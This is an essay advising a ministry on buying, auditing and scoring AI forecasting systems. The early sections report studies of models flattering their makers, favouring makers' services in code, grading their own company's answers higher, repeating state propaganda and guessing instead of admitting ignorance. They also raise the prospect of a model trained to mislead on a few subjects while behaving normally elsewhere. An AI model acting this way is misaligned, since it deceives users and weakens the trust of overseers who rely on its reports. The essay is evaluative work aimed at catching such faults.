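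Some AI models favour the company that made them, at least in how they discuss its controversies. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient about their own maker's controversies than about those of other companies. The study found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

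Programming tests have also found that some models favour their maker's services. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a preference of 18.8 percentage points for Google's services when writing code, and 39.2 points when working as an agent. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a slight preference against them when asked directly. A ministry that lets a model build its software could become tied to the model's maker. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude and GPT agents gave better grades to answers labelled as coming from their own company's models, though this may be because they rated those models as more capable.

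Political slant can also be measured. Finke and Casper cite research showing that the political views that models express partly match those of their creators. Alice, the assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, is an extreme case. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that Alice supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian.

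This evidence concerns what models write or choose. A model that describes its maker favourably could still correctly estimate the chance that a regulator will fine the company. The greater concern is that a company or state could train a model to mislead on a few subjects and behave normally on all others. None of these studies found this in a forecast, but ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss it because few of their questions would cover those subjects.

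Guessing is easier to measure, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis does this by counting how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

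These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so they aren't overall error rates. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time. One that answers 50% correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest is wrong 5.5% of the time. For a forecast, the danger is that the system guesses a fact along the way, such as the capacity of a power line, and the final probability doesn't show it.

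### Dependence on foreign models

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They want to ban these models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They argue that Beijing is using low prices to make other countries dependent, and that ordinary security tests may miss some of what the models can do.

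Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about specific risks, since any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. Uren is more worried that American laboratories will lose on price, because their models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. That comparison leaves out the cost of the computers a ministry would need to run a model itself.

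In a July letter published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairs had acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese open-weight models partly to avoid relying on a few proprietary suppliers. A Swedish ministry has even more reason to avoid such dependence, because American models are foreign too. An American laboratory or its government could cut off an online service overnight, but nobody abroad can switch off a model that the ministry has downloaded. If the ministry runs the model offline, its questions also stay within the ministry.

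The ministry would still be stuck with any slant the maker trained into the model, and would depend on the maker for a better version. I wouldn't rely on a Chinese model alone for questions about Taiwan, or on an American one alone for questions about American tariffs. Buying from a European supplier reduces the legal dependence but doesn't guarantee quality. In GDI's test, when the model from the French company Mistral repeated a contested claim, it presented the claim as true 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. A ministry that uses an online service could also run a downloaded model on the same questions every month to learn how much accuracy it would lose if the service stopped.

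### What to put in the contract

A track record applies to one version of a system, including its language model, instructions and search tools. The contract should name that version and require the supplier to keep it available for a fixed period, such as a year. Otherwise the record can quickly become irrelevant. When Demos published its results, OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use. A forecasting company can promise a stable version only if the laboratory that provides its language model promises to keep that model available, so the ministry should ask to see the laboratory's commitment.

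For every forecast, the supplier should log the question, the time, the system version, any market price and the answer from each run, and save copies of everything the system read. A list of citations is not enough, because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything. The log should include every run because answers vary. Mistral's model changed its answer about Volnoye each of the eight times GDI asked. With complete logs, officials can remove a planted story and run the forecast again. The ministry should own the logs so that it can take them to another supplier, and the contract should forbid the supplier to use the ministry's questions for other customers.

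The supplier should also give notice, perhaps 60 days, before it changes the language model, the search provider or a subcontractor, so that the ministry can run both versions on the same questions. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, but the supplier can report them the same day. The supplier should also disclose which language models it uses, or the government won't notice when several ministries depend on the same one. Xavier recommends a review every three or six months that covers incidents, near misses, model updates and dependence on suppliers.

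Auditors need to be able to ask the system their own questions and change its inputs, since a supplier's summary will show only what the supplier chose to test. Companies will object that this exposes trade secrets, but a confidentiality agreement can largely address that concern. A large laboratory may still refuse such terms to a single Swedish agency. Several governments could negotiate them together, as long as they don't all then buy the same model and share its errors.

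## Testing, scoring and withdrawing a system

A contract can give a ministry the right to test an AI forecaster, but the ministry still has to design the test. The safest design is a shadow trial, in which the system and the ministry's analysts forecast the same real questions while they are still open, and nobody acts on the system's forecasts. Because nobody acts on them, bad forecasts do no harm and the system can't improve its score by influencing the events it predicts. Using open questions also avoids the leaked answers that make backtests unreliable.

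### The first two years

A ministry could divide the work like this:

1. In months 1 to 3, officials who don't operate the system write the first questions and set the mix of subjects and horizons for the rest. The ministry chooses a scoring rule, a few simple baselines, the smallest gap in accuracy that would matter and the conditions for stopping. It gives a dated copy of all this to the national audit office.
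2. In months 4 to 15, the system and the analysts each answer about 65 questions a month, at the same time. The analysts record their probabilities before anyone opens the system's, and ministers see only the analysts' forecasts.
3. In months 16 to 18, the last questions resolve and the audit office calculates the scores. The ministry publishes every question, forecast and score, whoever won.
4. In months 19 to 24, if the system has passed, analysts start to see its forecasts on the kinds of question it did well on, after writing down their own. The scoring continues.

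The audit office needs the dated copy because a change of method can alter the result after the forecasts are made. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though they had made their forecasts in July 2024. The index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. A ministry that keeps the raw probabilities and outcomes can recalculate its scores.

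The unit that bought the system shouldn't score it. Sarma and colleagues ask for similar independence in forecasts of AI progress. They want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions of influential models and compare those models' predictions with outcomes as evidence arrives.

The European weather centre, ECMWF, has run a public trial of this kind since August 2025. Teams follow common rules to submit AI forecasts for three and four weeks ahead, and the centre publishes scores every week. According to ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest*, the teams forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall for the whole globe. The trial therefore produces far more outcomes in a month than a foreign ministry could collect in years.

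During a year of shadow forecasting, the ministry can add each new version of the supplier's model as it comes out and score it on the questions that are still open, since an AI forecast can cost only a few dollars. This addresses the objection that the supplier will have a better model before the year ends. The new version will have a shorter record, but it will be compared with the same analysts and baselines.

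### How many questions it takes

For each question, the audit office subtracts the system's Brier score from the analysts' score. If an event happens after the analysts said 60% and the system said 80%, the difference is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 in the system's favour. The gap is the average difference over all questions. Differences vary so much between questions that a short trial can easily show a gap by luck.

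The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the smallest gap worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.02, the ministry needs 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0004 = 784 questions, so the trial has 65 a month.

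A gap of 0.02 separates a forecaster who knows the true chances from one who is 14 percentage points off on every question (0.14² ≈ 0.02). Detecting half that gap would take four times as many questions, or 3,136. With only 100 questions, the ministry could reliably detect a gap of 0.056 or more, so most small pilots can identify only very bad or very good systems.

The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, which the ministry should check after the first hundred or so questions. If it turns out to be 0.3, the trial needs 1,764 questions. The trial mostly requires analysts' time. At half an hour each, 784 questions take one person 392 hours, or about ten working weeks.

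The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but four questions about the same election aren't. If questions come in groups of four and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the ministry needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many questions, or about 1,490. Spreading the questions over more subjects is better than adding more about the same crisis.

Officials will want to look at the results early. If they test for a difference five times during the trial and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%. They should test once, at the end, or set a stricter threshold for the earlier tests. If the two sides score equally after 784 questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.014 to 0.014. The ministry can say that any difference is probably small, which a trial with 100 questions could not show.

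### What VIEWS predicts and who uses it

Conflict researchers have gone further than most in testing forecasts publicly. Their best-known system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. It uses machine learning and is trained largely on records of past violence. According to Uppsala University, it produces monthly predictions up to three years ahead, for countries worldwide and for smaller areas in Africa and the Middle East. These areas are squares about 55 kilometres across near the equator.

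Forecasting three years ahead may be too ambitious. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a rival method over six months, argues that even 12 months is probably too far ahead to predict reliably how violence will rise and fall. VIEWS' director, Håvard Hegre, calls its forecasts for 2026 "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties", PRIO reports. Users should still score them, because a best estimate is a forecast.

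The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, partly for internal planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the system's funders. Because the subject is politically sensitive, governments rarely tell the developers how they use them. The exception is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is working with VIEWS on a fund that would release money early when conflict threatens food supplies. The fund had not started when PRIO wrote its report.

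The makers of VIEWS can therefore measure how accurate it is, but not whether it improves decisions. When asked how much the project had influenced how money was allocated, PRIO gave itself three out of five but explained that it couldn't know what role the forecasts played. A government that uses VIEWS would have to find out for itself by recording what it planned to do before seeing each forecast and what it did afterwards.

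### How the competition was scored

In April 2023 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to forecast monthly deaths in state-based conflicts, meaning those in which at least one side is a government. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. Each team forecast the years 2018 to 2023, using only data from before each year. They also had to submit forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 by late June 2024, before that period began (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*).

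The teams gave probabilities for a range of possible death tolls, because a single number does not show the most important risk, which is a massacre. For example, one forecast might give a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, and another a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one. Both average about one death, but only the first includes a possible massacre.

The main scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible number of deaths, it takes the forecast probability that the toll will be no higher than that number, subtracts 1 if this turned out to be true or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares, and a lower total is better. If a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, it scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 when nobody dies and 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 when 101 people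 die. The rule therefore heavily penalises confident forecasts of peace when a war breaks out.

The VIEWS team calculated the scores, but an outside committee of four was to judge the entries. It included an official from Germany's foreign ministry, which paid for the competition, and a former member of the UN's humanitarian office. The committee could also reward originality or work that others could easily repeat. A ministry should leave these criteria out of its own trial, since it is choosing a forecaster rather than encouraging research.

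### How the entries did against simple rules

Hegre and colleagues also scored several rules that need almost no expertise. For whole countries, the results were as follows:

| Simple rule | Average score, 2018–2023 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will die | 56.84 | 53.54 |
| The latest known month will repeat itself | 158.16 | 678.96 |
| Any of the past 12 months may repeat itself | 49.36 | 50.36 |
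| Any month from any country in the past 20 years may repeat itself | 56.17 | 52.72 |

The second rule probably failed in 2023 because the latest data it used came from October 2022, near the end of Ethiopia's very deadly war in Tigray. A system that beat only this rule would have looked very good if it had been the only baseline. A ministry should therefore use several baselines and judge the system against the best of them.

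The organisers added the third rule, "Conflictology", on the committee's advice, only after the competition had begun. The teams hadn't known about it, so Hegre and colleagues left it out of the official scoring. But in February 2025, partway through the live year, PRIO reported that Conflictology was ahead of every entry, for both countries and the smaller squares. In an earlier VIEWS competition, a forecast of no change had beaten most entries on common measures.

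One entry has since made a good case that it can beat the simple rules. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report that their models beat nearly all of these rules for the squares from 2018 to 2023, though the average improvement over the best rule was only 0.007. To interpret this figure, they scored simulated forecasts that put increasing shares of the violence in the wrong place. Each 10% misplaced worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. By that measure, the improvement is real but small, roughly equal to putting an extra 3 or 4% of violent cases in the right place. Their models also ranked first among the entries for the squares in the live year, though this doesn't show that they overtook Conflictology.

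Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their models against five simple rules. The models came fifth out of six when the ranking covered every country, and first when it covered only countries and years with violence. They always predict at least a small chance of violence, which slightly worsens their score in every peaceful country. Officials who need warnings of war will care more about the second ranking, but they should choose it before they see the scores. The models are also better at predicting where people will die than when.

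More data doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a model that uses only the place and time of past violence, yet outperforms the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure for all three types of violence it covers. VIEWS' makers have replaced that version, but a ministry should still ask how much a supplier's extra data improves its forecasts.

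### Scoring questions that resolve in 20 years

None of this testing works for a forecast of Swedish electricity demand in 2045. A ministry could ask 784 questions about the 2040s, but it would have to wait about 20 years for the outcomes, and by then nobody will still be using the system. Sarma and colleagues see a similar problem with forecasts about advanced AI, too few of which have come due for anyone to check their calibration. Three methods give partial evidence sooner.

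The first uses milestones. The ministry could ask for three probabilities: that demand passes 160 TWh in 2030, that it reaches 300 TWh in 2045 if it passed 160 TWh in 2030, and that it reaches 300 TWh in 2045 if it didn't. Suppose the system answers 30%, 25% and 4%. Its overall forecast for 2045 should then be 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 4%, or about 10%. In 2031 officials can score the 30% forecast. If demand did pass 160 TWh, they can also check whether the system's forecast for 2045 has risen to about 25%, and ask for an explanation if it hasn't.

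Milestones for 2030 can't show whether demand will follow the forecast path to 2045. Data centres could push demand past 160 TWh by 2030 even if the steel projects that would take it to 300 TWh by 2045 collapse. A milestone can also come too early to reveal skill. Tetlock's nuclear specialists showed no advantage after five years, so a ministry that had judged them then would have dismissed its best long-range forecasters.

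Consistency checks need no waiting at all. Demand can't exceed 320 TWh without also exceeding 300, so a system that gives the first a 12% chance and the second 10% has made a mistake. Replacing both figures with 11% would improve the combined Brier score whatever happens:

| Demand in 2045 | Score with 12% and 10% | Score with 11% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 300 TWh | 0.0244 | 0.0242 |
| Between 300 and 320 TWh | 0.8244 | 0.8042 |
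| Over 320 TWh | 1.5844 | 1.5842 |

Officials can generate hundreds of such checks by changing the date, the threshold or the wording. People often fail them. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, which explains some of the difference, but 69 years seems long for adoption alone. Reframing a question could move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

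A system that fails many consistency checks is unreliable, but one that passes them all can still be wrong. For example, a forecast that solar installations will stay flat for 25 years can be consistent but inaccurate. Suppliers can also adjust forecasts to agree with each other without making any of them more accurate.

The last method is to ask today's experts, or the system, to predict what a panel of experts will say in two years about demand in 2045. The ministry can score the prediction once the panel answers. The method also makes forecasters take expected news into account now. If they think the panel is equally likely to say 10% or 20%, and they trust the panel, their own forecast today should be 15%.

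But this method rewards people for predicting opinion, which can be wrong for decades. In 2010 a forecaster could have scored well by predicting that the next few official projections for solar power would also be too low. Opinion can also change quickly for reasons nobody foresaw. The 2047 date in the survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier than the date in the previous year's survey. A ministry can use the method to find out who notices new evidence first, but it should not treat agreement with a future panel as accuracy.

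### Britain's yearly check on its own forecasts

Official forecasters can do much of this without AI. A 2011 law requires Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to compare its forecasts with outcomes every year and explain the differences, as Livermore, a Treasury minister, described in *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines successive forecasts for the financial year 2024–25 and attributes much of the error to unexpected shocks, above all the 2022 energy price shock.

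That was useful in June 2026, during another energy shock in Britain. The OBR drew lessons for forecasting the shock's effects and argued for more analysis of risks and scenarios around the central forecast. It also revisited the scenarios it had published in July 2020, during the pandemic, and made a first check of its method for estimating how government spending affects growth. The report includes a chapter on refining the forecasts, and the OBR publishes a database of changes to its economic model alongside it.

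Yearly evaluation doesn't guarantee quick correction. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, after overestimating productivity for much of the previous 15 years. The errors were visible, but each new forecast required a judgment about whether the weakness would last. For an AI system, a ministry can decide in advance that after a set number of misses in the same direction, the supplier must change the assumption behind them or defend it in writing.

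### When to withdraw a system

The ministry should withdraw the system for low scores only if it falls behind the best baseline over a longer period, such as two years, because one quarter's scores depend too much on chance. Suppose the ministry scores 100 questions a quarter after the trial, and the system is truly better than the baseline by 0.02. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, the system will still fall behind in about 16% of quarters, and the chance that this happens at least once in two years is 75%. Signs that the old scores no longer apply justify an immediate pause.

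One warning sign is that a system's confidence stays the same after a shock. In a contest to forecast the density of the upper atmosphere, which slows satellites down, one entry led the public ranking throughout. *Challenge Results* reports that it then gave flat forecasts in the final test, when solar activity went beyond the range its designers had allowed for, and finished sixth. A ministry can watch for this by counting surprises. If a system gives 40 independent events a 5% chance each, about two should happen, and the chance of six or more is 1.4%. After a war or a financial crisis the events are no longer independent, so six surprises might have one cause. They are still a good reason to stop relying on the system until someone has found that cause.

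Another warning sign is that officials stop overruling the system. If they used to reject 15% of its forecasts and then accept 40 in a row, chance is an unlikely explanation (0.85⁴⁰ is about 0.15%). Comparing the system's forecasts with the analysts' own helps to show whether the system has improved or the officials have stopped checking. If the two sets still differ as much as before but the final forecast always matches the system's, the analysts have probably stopped arguing for their own.

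The third sign is that an update changes the forecasts and the supplier can't explain why. The ministry should keep a fixed set of about 100 open questions and put them to the old and new versions on the same day. If two runs of the old version typically differ by 3 percentage points, and the new version differs from the old by 9, the supplier has to explain what changed. Until it does, the ministry should keep using the old version.

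Public systems change too. In 2025 the VIEWS team moved all its forecasts to completely rewritten software. PRIO says this made the system much more robust, but any agency with a trigger tied to the old forecasts should compare them with the new ones before relying on the new system. PRIO also reports that the project's database became extremely hard to maintain, especially after staff changes. A ministry that builds its own system should treat losing the people who understand it as a reason to pause it, even if the forecasts still look normal.

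Finally, a system can appear to improve because officials ask it easier questions. Suppose its average Brier score is 0.02 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall average is 0.11. If four-fifths of the questions are easy, the average falls to 0.056, although the system is no more accurate on either kind. Comparing the system with a baseline only partly solves the problem, because the mix of questions affects that comparison too. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market price where the market is least certain.

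An analyst who knows that the system is good at elections and bad at coups will naturally ask it about elections, even without intending to skew the test. The ministry should compare each quarter's questions with the mix it fixed at the start, and have policy units that don't see the scores write some of the questions. If the system does well only on questions that its own users chose, the ministry should return it to shadow mode until it does well on questions that others chose.
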